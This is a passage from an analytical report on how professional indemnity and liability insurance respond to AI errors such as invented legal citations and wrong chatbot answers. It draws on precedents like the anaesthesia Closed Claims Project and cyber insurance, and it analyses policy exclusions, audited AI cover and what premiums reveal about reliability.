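Courts also consider what lawyers do once someone spots the problem. One appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In the English case *Cork v Smith*, the judge criticised an explanation that was written with AI and was still wrong, according to Browne Jacobson's *When AI 'hallucinates' in court*.

### Whether insurers paid for invented citations

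Lawyers normally have to pay court fines themselves, but their insurance may cover a client's loss. If a judge strikes out a brief because it cites invented cases and the client loses as a result, the client may sue for malpractice. The law firm LGWM knew of no reported appellate decision on whether a lawyer's policy covers such a claim. It thought that failing to verify AI-generated citations closely resembles ordinary negligent research, which most policies cover.

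The Utah State Bar's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* warns that if a lawyer cannot show reasonable care in using an AI tool, the insurer could argue that no professional service took place. An insurance adviser quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, intend to cover AI-related claims when firms use AI "appropriately".

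I find the "no professional service" argument unattractive. Negligence cover is meant to pay for careless work, and clients of the most careless lawyers need it most. But accepting the argument could make lawyers check their work more, because they would risk paying the whole claim themselves.

AI liability claims against lawyers seem to be emerging, and Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters see rising losses. Settlements are often confidential, so insurers may have paid some of these claims without leaving a public record. According to Insurance Insider US, law firms could be among the first professional firms to face tighter policy wording on AI, or AI exclusions, after the global firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a filing with more than 40 AI errors.

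### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to write a report. The published report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Paoli 2025). Deloitte replaced the report of 4 July 2025 with a corrected version dated 26 September (Willison 2025).

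Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's value, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the firm did not directly blame the errors on AI.

The department got back part of the price. Professional indemnity insurance mainly covers a different kind of payment, compensation for harm caused by bad advice. Deloitte may well have paid the refund itself, though whether an insurer contributed is not public.

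Checking the references would have cost far less than the refund. If the report had 150 references and each took ten minutes to look up, the check would take 25 hours and cost A$5,000 at A$200 an hour. It would be worth doing if the chance of having to refund A$97,000 exceeded about 5%. A large consultancy also has a reputation to protect, which makes it harder to explain the missing check by cost alone.

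The department said only that later contracts may include stricter rules on AI-generated content, according to NDTV. A useful clause would require the consultant to confirm that a named person had opened every source, and would specify in advance the refund owed if that was untrue. A clause that only required disclosure of AI use would have given the department reason to be suspicious without making anyone check the references.

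### Minimum terms for solicitors in England and Wales

Solicitors' insurers may exclude only the losses that the SRA lists, such as bodily injury, the firm's own trading debts, fines and war. The list does not include AI errors. Insurers may exclude losses from cyber-attacks and computer failures, but must still cover clients' civil claims against the firm. If an AI system drafts a defective will and a disappointed heir sues the solicitor, the insurer cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that software made the mistake.

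The insurer must pay even if the firm lied when it applied for the policy. It can then try to recover money from the people who lied or condoned the lie. In other professions, an insurer can often reduce its payment. If a surveyor paid £8,000 for a policy that would have cost £10,000 if she had described her use of AI honestly, her insurer might pay only 80% of a claim.

These terms protect clients very well, but they remove one incentive to check AI output, because a solicitor who promises to check all of it and then does not is still insured. The insurer therefore has to influence the firm before an error happens, through the questions it asks, the premium, the excess or a refusal to offer cover.

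Refusing cover is the strongest of these measures, because a firm that cannot find an insurer must close after a limited period of extended cover. The SRA lets insurers set premiums on almost any basis, including past claims and the kind of work a firm does. An insurer could therefore charge more to a firm that uses AI without reviewing the results.

Competition among insurers currently makes both threats weak. Lockton's *Solicitors' Professional Indemnity Insurance Market Report* (2026) says that insurers are offering more cover than firms want to buy. Premium rates are falling, and some policies now last up to 18 months. A firm that dislikes one insurer's AI conditions can probably find another insurer.

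### What insurers ask and whether firms check more

The only question about AI on the 20-page Marsh form is whether the firm has a policy on it, and the firm must add brief details. Other insurers ask for more. Underwriters want to know how a firm uses AI in each area of practice, what rules govern it and whether staff have been trained, according to Today's Conveyancer's *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form*. One firm owner, discussing the number of AI questions at renewal, told the Law Gazette, "I'm not sure I had all the right answers."

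A firm's written policy is easy to obtain but is weak evidence that anyone follows it. An insurer would learn more by asking for the last fifty documents the firm drafted with AI, the errors reviewers found in them and how long they spent reviewing. The Marsh form includes a question about whether the firm reviews the files of every lawyer, including partners, and the answer may reveal more about AI errors than the answer to the form's question about AI.

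Insurers also don't ask every firm the new questions at each renewal, because many firms can renew with a short declaration and complete a full form only about every three years. Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors’ PII renewal review* (2026) offered to discuss shorter forms and longer policies with clients. These save paperwork, but a firm could adopt several new AI systems between full forms.

Practice is at the same early stage outside law. An insurance trainer told Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, that insurers were starting to consider AI rules, staff training and human review, but called the practice "directional rather than formalized".

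There is little evidence that these questions have made firms check more. Firms have probably written more AI policies, because insurers ask for them on their forms. Courts have imposed more specific duties. Florida's Supreme Court issued a rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). In May 2026 a federal court in Maine struck out a brief and required firm procedures and certification, according to Charlotin.

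Insurance prices are also slow to reflect new errors. A client may not discover a defect in a contract for years, and Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* gives this delay as a reason to ask about AI now. In June 2026, Lockton found that the frequency of solicitors' claims was fairly stable, but few claims about recent AI-drafted contracts could have arrived by then.

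### The anaesthesia Closed Claims Project

Insurers' files can help a profession improve even when premiums alone do not. For example, American anaesthetists in the 1980s made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums were rising fast. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how the society's president started a set of safety programmes in 1984, including a study of insurance claims.

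Serious anaesthetic injuries are rare, so no single hospital saw enough of them to find a pattern. Insurers had the details in one place, because the file on a *closed claim* (one that has ended) usually contains medical records, staff statements, expert opinions and the amount paid. Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and summarised each file on a standard form, leaving out names. By 1999 they had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 organisations.

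In 14 of the first 900 claims, a healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six of these patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, although staff had managed the emergencies appropriately by the standards of the time. The researchers recommended giving adrenaline earlier.

A larger group of claims involved breathing. Some patients received too little air, and in others the breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two devices can reveal these problems in time. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* by Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989), reviewers judged that the two devices together could have prevented 93% of the mishaps that better monitoring might have avoided. Those mishaps cost 11 times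 as much as the others.

The society used the claims data when it wrote standards that required these devices. Some insurers offered doctors financial incentives to adopt them. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes discounts of 20% in Alabama and up to 25% in Texas. In Massachusetts, the annual premium for an anaesthetist who followed the standards fell from $24,268 to about $13,800 by 1990.

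Massachusetts had been seeing six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen, but there were only two between January 1988 and February 1990. The numbers are small and more claims could have arrived later, but they are consistent with monitoring having worked. In Colorado, one insurer published guidelines without offering a discount and claims there also fell, so doctors may have needed the information more than the discount.

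The national data changed in the same direction, according to figures from Cheney and from Karen Posner (2001), in *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*.

| Share of anaesthesia claims | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Involved death or brain damage | 56% | 31–32% |
| Began with a breathing problem | 36% | 14% |
| Ended with a payment | 64% | 45% |

These figures are shares of claims, not death rates, because the project had no data on how many anaesthetics patients had received. The share of severe claims would also fall if patients claimed more often for minor injuries. For that to explain the whole change, minor claims would have had to nearly triple while severe ones stayed the same. Cheney thought the large fall in premiums implied fewer severe injuries overall.

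Claims for inadequate breathing and misplaced tubes fell, while claims for difficult intubation, which the monitors would not be expected to prevent, stayed fairly constant. This suggests that the monitors contributed to the fall, because a general improvement in medicine or a change in patients' willingness to sue would probably have affected all three kinds of claim.

The project's own effect is harder to judge. Hospitals had been using the devices since the mid-1980s, and the Massachusetts discount began in 1987, two years before the study with the 93% figure appeared. Cheney accepted that the society might have written its standards anyway, but said that the claims were the only substantial national evidence at the time. The monitors probably account for much of the fall in severe breathing claims, and the project probably helped them spread, but its data cannot show what share of any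 fall in deaths the project caused.

An equivalent project for lawyers' AI errors would need the same detail. The record does not identify the AI tool in about four in five of the American lawyer cases that Vaquill counted. Insurers could ask which tool and version was involved in each error, what instructions it was given and what checks were made, then pool the answers without naming firms. They would also have to work faster, because an anaesthesia claim took about five years to reach the database, and a law firm would have replaced its AI system several times in that period.

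### A proposal to insure AI legal services

Some companies sell AI legal help directly to people who cannot afford a lawyer. These companies often deny liability in their terms, and many are too small to pay for a widespread error. Having a lawyer review everything would make the services expensive again. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes insurance as an alternative.

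Under the proposal, a user harmed by bad advice would claim directly from the provider's insurer through a simple process, without going to court. The insurer would set an acceptable error rate for each type of task and monitor the service through automated audits, random samples and complaints. Providers with more errors would pay higher premiums. In the paper's example, an AI error causes a court to dismiss a user's $5,000 small claim. The user receives $5,000, of which the provider bears the first $1,000.

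Amir and colleagues argue that this would push providers to become more accurate, but they offer no data. A simple calculation shows what the claim depends on. Suppose a service handles 50,000 cases a year and 1% go wrong, each costing the user $5,000. An improvement costing $400,000 a year would prevent half of those 500 errors, and so $1.25 million of harm. If *q* is the claim rate and *r* is the share of the insurer's savings that it passes on in lower premiums, the improvement breaks even when

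*q* × 250 × ($1,000 + *r* × $4,000) = $400,000

| Share of savings passed on | Claim rate above which the improvement pays |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Half | 53% |
| All | 32% |

The $1,000 payment is too small to justify the improvement by itself, even if every harmed user claims. Most of the incentive has to come from the premium, and the insurer has to adjust it generously. Even so, a modest incentive would be better than what a provider has now if its terms successfully exclude all liability.

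Reviewing a random sample of cases could reveal errors that users do not report, but it is expensive when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer would need to review about 4,700 cases before the change and 4,700 after it. At $50 a case, that would cost about $470,000, more than the improvement itself. Automated audits would be cheaper, but the insurer would have to know how often the auditing software was wrong.

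The insurer would also have to decide what the user had lost. If the dismissed $5,000 claim had only a 40% chance of success, it was worth about $2,000. Paying the full $5,000 would attract people with weak cases, but assessing every case would require the legal work the scheme is meant to avoid.

Amir and colleagues sensibly suggest starting with errors that are easy to identify, such as missed filing deadlines. Anaesthetists' insurers similarly rewarded doctors for using two monitors, without trying to measure each doctor's error rate. An insurer of AI legal services could give a discount for software that checks every deadline and looks up every cited case. Charlotin has already built an automated reference checker. Someone would still have to read the cases, because an AI system can cite a real decision and misstate what the judge decided.

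## Insurance against AI errors: exclusions, new policies and audits

If a client sues an English solicitor over an AI error, the solicitor's insurance will usually cover any compensation. Few other businesses have such secure cover. During 2026, many American insurers gained the right to exclude AI errors from ordinary business policies, while a few specialist insurers sold policies that explicitly cover them. Both changes could affect oversight, because a deployer without cover has to pay for its own errors, and a specialist insurer can require tests before it agrees to provide cover.

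### Silent cover

Like a solicitor's policy, an ordinary business policy may cover AI errors without mentioning AI. Insurers call this *silent cover*. It accounted for more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

Silent cover creates moral hazard with little to offset it. A deployer pays the same premium whether or not it tests its chatbot, and often nobody asks whether it does. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in 2025 and concluded that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, yet only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte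 survey had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers faced a similar problem about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that nobody had priced. They responded by adding exclusions and creating a new product, cyber insurance (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

### The generative AI exclusions

Many American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, they have been able to add ISO's generative AI exclusions to general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury, property damage and some other harms.

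| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it removes from cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and invasion of privacy. "Completed operations" means harm that appears after a contractor has finished a job.

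The forms exclude cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from an association of insurance agents, says they define it as a machine-learning system that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The exclusion applies whether the business built the system or bought it, and even incidental use may trigger it, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. If a builder used AI for one cost estimate, the exclusion could apply to a later claim about the whole project.

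These three forms would have made no difference to Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. Moffatt lost money on a fare and suffered no injury or property damage, so an American general liability policy would probably not have covered the claim. Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more for most chatbot errors.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's exclusion, designed for professional policies and policies that protect company directors, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including predictions, recommendations and decisions, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026). That definition would include a model that scores loan applications, but ISO's might not.

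The word "alleged" is the most troubling part, because if a customer mentions AI in a lawsuit, the insurer could refuse to defend the company even when an employee made the mistake without using AI. Jones Day, a law firm writing for policyholders, notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly and require clear language. It advises companies to negotiate exceptions for incidental use of AI. Large companies may be able to get these exceptions, but small ones will probably have to accept the insurer's standard form.

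### How widely insurers use the exclusions

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. The filings do not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but has said that it has no current plans to use it.

The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance seller. By 31 July 2026 it had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Each record concerns a filing in a state, not a policy, so an insurer that filed three forms in each of 40 states could create 120 records without adding an exclusion to any customer's contract.

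*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that she expected insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion rapidly. She also saw reasons for them to hesitate. Customers who use AI every day may prefer a competitor's policy, and some insurers may choose to charge for the risk instead. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells replacement cover.

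Brokers have also objected to the broadest wording. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Meanwhile, Verisk was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

### How three policies could all fail to cover one error

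Suppose an American electrical contractor's chatbot wrongly tells a café owner that her wiring can power a new oven, and the resulting fire causes $80,000 of damage. The contractor has general liability, cyber and professional insurance, but each insurer may have a reason not to pay.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and property damage | CG 40 47 excludes damage arising out of generative AI |
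| Cyber | Break-ins to computer systems and data breaches | Nobody broke in or took any data |
| Professional | Losses from negligent work or advice | An exclusion like Berkley's removes claims that involve AI |

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "gap risk". The law firm warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, sometimes by changing a definition instead of adding an obvious exclusion. A contractor who only searches each policy for "AI" could miss such a change.

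The result also depends on what the café owner sues over. If she sues over the chatbot's advice, the AI exclusions clearly matter. If she sues because the contractor's electrician later connected the oven without checking the wiring, the contractor can argue that an ordinary human mistake caused the fire, but the insurer may reply that the damage still arose partly out of the chatbot's answer.

Suppose instead that she discovers the problem before switching the oven on and loses only $3,000 in return costs. The general liability insurer would have no injury or damage to pay for, whether or not its policy includes CG 40 47. Only the professional policy is likely to help, so a broad exclusion in that policy could leave the contractor to pay the $3,000.

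### Whether exclusions make deployers more careful

An exclusion can improve oversight by removing moral hazard. The company in the earlier chatbot example gained nothing from testing when an insurer paid every claim for a fixed premium. With an exclusion, the company would have to pay the claims itself, so testing could save it money again.

The benefit disappears when fewer than 40% of customers claim, because testing then costs the company more than it saves, with or without insurance.

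Exclusions can be harmful when losses are large. If an electrical contractor has $200,000 in assets and its chatbot causes a $2 million fire, the contractor can pay at most a tenth of the damage, so it also has less incentive to prevent the fire. Insurance would have compensated the victim, and the insurer would have had a reason to ask about the chatbot.

Under a blanket exclusion, a company that tests every AI answer loses the same cover as one that tests none. The exclusion may even lead some firms to keep fewer records of their AI use, because those records give the insurer evidence for refusing a claim.

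CSIS thinks the main effect will be less use of AI, because for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". This seems too strong for ordinary chatbots. Air Canada could easily afford C$812.02, and the BMW dealership in Toronto could afford to honour a bad offer. The argument is more convincing where one error could ruin a company or business customers insist on proof of insurance before signing a contract. The effect also depends on what policies insurers offer next. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears that AI would be uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market would develop.

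The CSIS analysis recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed that idea, and one of Fathom's staff co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

### An audited policy from application to claim

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, sells cover of up to $50 million per client. To get it, a client must have its AI system certified against AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC wrote. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has three authors who work for AIUC, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, and others who work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. The paper discloses AIUC's interest in the standard and compares it with three alternatives. It is useful on how an audited policy can work, but it is written partly from a seller's point of view.

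If a travel company wants to insure a refund chatbot, the report recommends that the underwriter ask whether the system deals with customers, whether it can act or only make recommendations, and how much human oversight it has. The underwriter should also find out who manages the risk, what power they have, and what the company's logs of past incidents contain. These questions go much further than the usual question of whether the company has an AI policy.

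The company then has to meet the standard's controls. AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards to reduce false answers, such as filters that check an answer against source documents and citations that customers can see. ISO 42001, a management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, does not mention false answers. Its nearest control is for an organisation to define and document how it checks its system, with no minimum score.

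Next, outside evaluators run standardised tests, and the chatbot must reach set benchmarks to be certified. The report recommends that insurers use two kinds of test. In a performance evaluation, testers ask the chatbot realistic questions and count its mistakes to estimate how often it fails. In red teaming, they estimate how badly it could fail by trying to trick it, for example into revealing another customer's booking.

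AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter. This matters because the supplier can change the underlying model, and the company can change its refund rules, long after the first audit. Suppose the chatbot gives one million answers a year and a model update raises its error rate from 1% to 3% the day after a test. If nobody notices earlier, it makes about 5,000 extra errors before the next quarterly test, compared with 20,000 if testing were annual. At $100 an error, quarterly testing could prevent up to $1.5 million of harm. A company that relied only on the insurer's tests would still leave the fault in place for three months, while a short nightly check of refund answers could find it in a day.

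Under the report's blueprint, a client whose system's performance falls has time to repair it before a second round of tests. A client that fixes the fault keeps its certificate and terms of cover; otherwise, it may have to pay a higher premium or be unable to renew. The report also lists lapsed certification as a possible ground for refusing a claim. That would give deployers a strong reason to keep up their oversight, but customers harmed while the chatbot was performing badly could lose the insurance money. English solicitors' clients do not face this risk, because the insurer must pay first and recover the money from dishonest lawyers afterwards.

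The excess could decide whether the policy covers everyday errors. CSIS gives AIUC's limit but not its excess, so this example assumes an excess of $25,000. If 5,000 customers each lose $100, the total loss is $500,000. The insurer pays $475,000 if the policy treats all the errors as one claim, but nothing if it treats each error as a separate claim. The report suggests that policies should specify what makes a group of AI errors count as one loss, such as a single faulty dataset.

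To assess the claim, the insurer needs logs of the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the documents it retrieved. The insurer may also rerun the question on the underlying model without the travel company's instructions. If the same mistake appears, the supplier's model is a likely cause. If it does not, the company may have given the chatbot the wrong refund rules.

The report recommends excluding losses from failures in the underlying model, because three suppliers account for over 80% of business use and one fault could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once, which insurers call *accumulation risk*. The exclusion would protect insurers from losses they cannot spread. But many false answers start in the underlying model, so a deployer could pass every test and still have no cover for the kind of error it most wanted to insure against.

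### Policies with other triggers

CSIS describes a different arrangement at Munich Re, which has offered a product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the client agree on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than the target. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring it in this way.

This trigger can solve the problem of customers who never claim. Suppose a lender insures a system against an error rate above 1%, and the actual rate reaches 3%. The insurer has to pay even if none of the affected borrowers has noticed, so it has a reason to prevent every measured error. A liability insurer saves money only by preventing errors that lead to claims.

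The insurer pays the policyholder, however, and borrowers receive none of the money unless the lender uses it to compensate them. The insurer must also control the measurements, because a lender that expects a payment when its system fails has less reason to maintain it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that such guarantees will make up a shrinking share of the market. AIUC sells a competing kind of policy, so it has an interest in that prediction.

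Armilla sells policies, backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis, that cover AI underperformance and false answers up to $25 million. AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes a shop that uses ChatGPT to answer customers.

Testudo targets this kind of business. Its policy, on sale since January 2026, covers legal claims over AI output, including claims like Moffatt's for financial loss from a negligent misstatement. According to Big “I”, Testudo promised to offer cover without time-consuming audits. It offers reports on clients' exposure to AI risk and monitors lawsuits involving AI, but neither measures how often a client's chatbot is wrong.

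A deployer that expects to fail AIUC's tests may therefore prefer a policy like Testudo's. If many do, AIUC will have the safer clients, but its audits will have moved risky systems to another insurer without improving them.

### Whether insurers reduce harm

Legal scholars have debated for years whether insurers can act as private regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that they can. As Trout describes their argument, insurers assess risks and set conditions much as a regulator does, then investigate claims as a court would.

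Electrical safety is the most encouraging precedent. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its certificates became a condition of insurance long before building codes referred to them. In 1996 Underwriters Laboratories published a standard for devices that cut the power when a wire sparks, and the national electrical code required such devices from 1999. Residential fires involving electrical faults fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Other improvements to houses and appliances probably contributed to the fall. Insurers helped create the standard, though building codes did much of the enforcing.

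Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more doubtful in 2022. Their examples include insurers that failed to control moral hazard, charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. If an insurer pays for research into better tests, its competitors may also use the results.

Trout tries to explain why both sides can find good examples. He starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. It can be less careful than it should be if, for example, it lacks the money to pay for the harm, its managers are overconfident, it faces pressure from competitors or it hopes for a government bailout. Insurance then reduces care further through moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit, while the insurer's inspections and conditions increase care. Insurance reduces harm only if the inspections and conditions increase care by more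 than moral hazard reduces it.

How much an insurer can usefully add to a firm's care depends on how much care the firm already takes. Suppose the right level of care is 100. A firm whose mistakes hurt its own customers might already be at 90, because it fears both lawsuits and lost sales, so even a good insurer could add only 10 before care became excessive. A firm whose rare accident could ruin thousands of strangers might be at only 40, because it could not pay for the damage and the victims would not be its customers, so a good insurer could add 60.

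This is why Trout sees the most scope for insurers in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, and much less in small risks and product accidents. A passenger misled by an airline's chatbot, for example, may complain, leave a bad review and book with another airline next time, so the airline already has reasons to improve the chatbot.

The argument is less convincing when customers do not notice the error. A passenger who is wrongly told that no refund is due, and believes it, will not switch airlines, so market pressure may be much weaker than Trout's general rule implies. A liability insurer cannot do much about this, because it pays nothing unless the passenger claims, so it has no more reason than the airline to look for the error.

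Insurers could still help where testing is too expensive for one firm. At a claim rate of 10%, the chatbot company in the earlier example would spend £200,000 on testing to save £50,000 in claims. An insurer with 100 such clients might develop one set of tests for £200,000 and spend £20,000 adapting and running it for each client. Testing would then cost £2.2 million in total and save £5 million in claims. The clients would be more careful than they would be without insurance, even though each error is small.

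The saving depends on the clients' chatbots being similar enough to share tests, and on the policy covering errors as small as £100. With a high excess, the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent such errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written a year after Trout's article, is more optimistic about ordinary deployers, largely because it assumes that insurers will cooperate on data and standards, though it acknowledges that competition makes this unlikely by default.

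### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of these arguments, since it also covers software that changes quickly. Insurers initially relied on questionnaires that clients completed about once a year. Clients often answered incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and a correct answer could soon be out of date. For example, a company might truthfully report in January that all its staff used two-factor authentication, then buy a smaller firm without it in March.

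Competition for new customers made the problem worse, because an underwriter who insisted on strong security could lose business to one who did not. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2020 and 2021. Insurers' losses rose and premiums then rose abruptly, which suggests that earlier premiums had been too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that earlier minimum requirements could have spread better login security and reduced the damage.

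Insurance may even have encouraged some attacks. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, argue that insurers may have financed criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms. The study found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and that they set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. AI insurance could similarly encourage customers to trick chatbots into making generous offers, if those customers know that an insurer will pay. This problem would not arise with a wrong answer about a refund, because nobody profits from causing one deliberately.

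Cyber insurers have since improved their methods. Many now scan a client's internet-facing systems automatically and warn it about weaknesses during the policy. Some also get information from cloud providers about how clients have configured their security. Outside scans miss a lot, but CSIS goes too far in concluding that cyber insurers never acquired tools to see inside their clients' security.

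A public chatbot is in some ways easier to check than a company's network. An insurer could send it a hundred refund questions every night and compare the answers with the company's refund policy. These tests would not show whether employees carefully review the decisions of AI systems used inside the company, just as a cyber scan cannot show whether staff will open a dangerous email.

### What the gap between cyber insurers shows

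Supporters of regulation by insurance point to large differences between cyber insurers' *loss ratios*, the claims they pay divided by the premiums they earn. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. The gap between the lowest and highest quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes this as evidence that choosing customers carefully and helping them with security led to fewer and smaller claims.

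An insurer can have a low loss ratio without making any client safer. Suppose an insurer earns $1 million in premiums and its clients suffer $600,000 of losses, all of which it pays, so its loss ratio is 60%. The table shows four ways to halve that ratio.

| What the insurer does instead | Premiums | Claims paid | Loss ratio | Has insurance made clients safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges twice as much | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | 30% | No |
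| Pays only half of each loss | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 30% | Not necessarily |
| Picks clients that were already safer | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 30% | No |
| Helps clients prevent half their losses | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 30% | Yes |

Selecting clients could improve security indirectly if firms tighten their security to qualify for cover. Leaving clients with half of each loss could also make them more careful, but the loss ratio would fall even if they were no more careful. Luck also affects the results. A quarter of 20 groups is only five, and one very large claim can move an insurer from the best quarter to the worst. Sorting insurers by their results always produces a gap between the best and the worst, even if they all work the same way.

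The widening in 2020 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every insurer's losses had risen by 40% while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would have risen by 40%. A gap of 53 points would then have grown to about 74, without any insurer protecting its clients better. The report notes that the gap narrowed again after premiums rose. This confirms that the gap depends on prices as well as security.

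The report argues that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences, and some insurers probably did help their clients. A German survey it cites offers more direct support. Losses to insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that bought cyber insurance may already have cared more about security, and insurers may have rejected applicants that did not. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow similar firms before and after some of them bought insurance, and count attacks and losses instead of comparing claims with premiums.

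AI insurers that retest their clients could collect this evidence more easily. They could compare each client's first test results with its results a year later, and run the same tests on similar deployers that had not bought cover. They would need this comparison group because newer models may reduce errors for insured and uninsured deployers alike. An insurer would also have to keep publishing the results of clients that dropped out. Otherwise, its remaining clients would look safer as a group whenever a client left after a bad test.

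## What insurance prices can reveal about AI reliability

An insurer that underestimates how often its clients' AI systems fail will pay more in claims than it expected, so it has a strong reason to estimate the failure rate well. Its prices could therefore reveal something about the systems' reliability even when deployers publish nothing about it.

Insurers of nuclear power stations had very little data when they estimated the risk of serious accidents. They expected about one per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

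The price of AI insurance is much harder to interpret than the price of nuclear insurance, because most chatbot errors never lead to a claim. A serious nuclear accident almost always leads to claims, so the price of nuclear cover can follow the accident rate closely.

### The parts of a premium

In its simplest form, a premium for a chatbot is

premium = *N* × *e* × *q* × *L* × (1 + loading)

*N* is the number of answers a year, *e* is the share that are harmfully wrong, *q* is the claim rate and *L* is the average amount the insurer pays on a claim. Their product is the total the insurer expects to pay in claims each year. The *loading* is what the insurer adds for costs, profit and uncertainty, expressed here as a share of that total.

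Suppose a company pays £60,000 to insure a chatbot that gives 1,000,000 answers a year, with a loading of 50% and an average claim of £100. The insurer then expects to pay £40,000 in claims (£60,000 ÷ 1.5), which is 400 claims. The table shows how many errors could produce that many claims.

| Claim rate | Harmful errors a year | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 40,000 | 4% |
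| 4% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The premium alone does not show whether a chatbot is wrong 1% or 4% of the time. The insurer may not know either, and it has little need to, because 400 claims cost it the same at both error rates. But customers lose £1 million a year at the 1% rate and £4 million at the 4% rate.

A falling premium can be a bad sign. If the company hides its complaints form and the claim rate drops from 4% to 2%, the premium should eventually halve, even though the chatbot makes as many mistakes as before.

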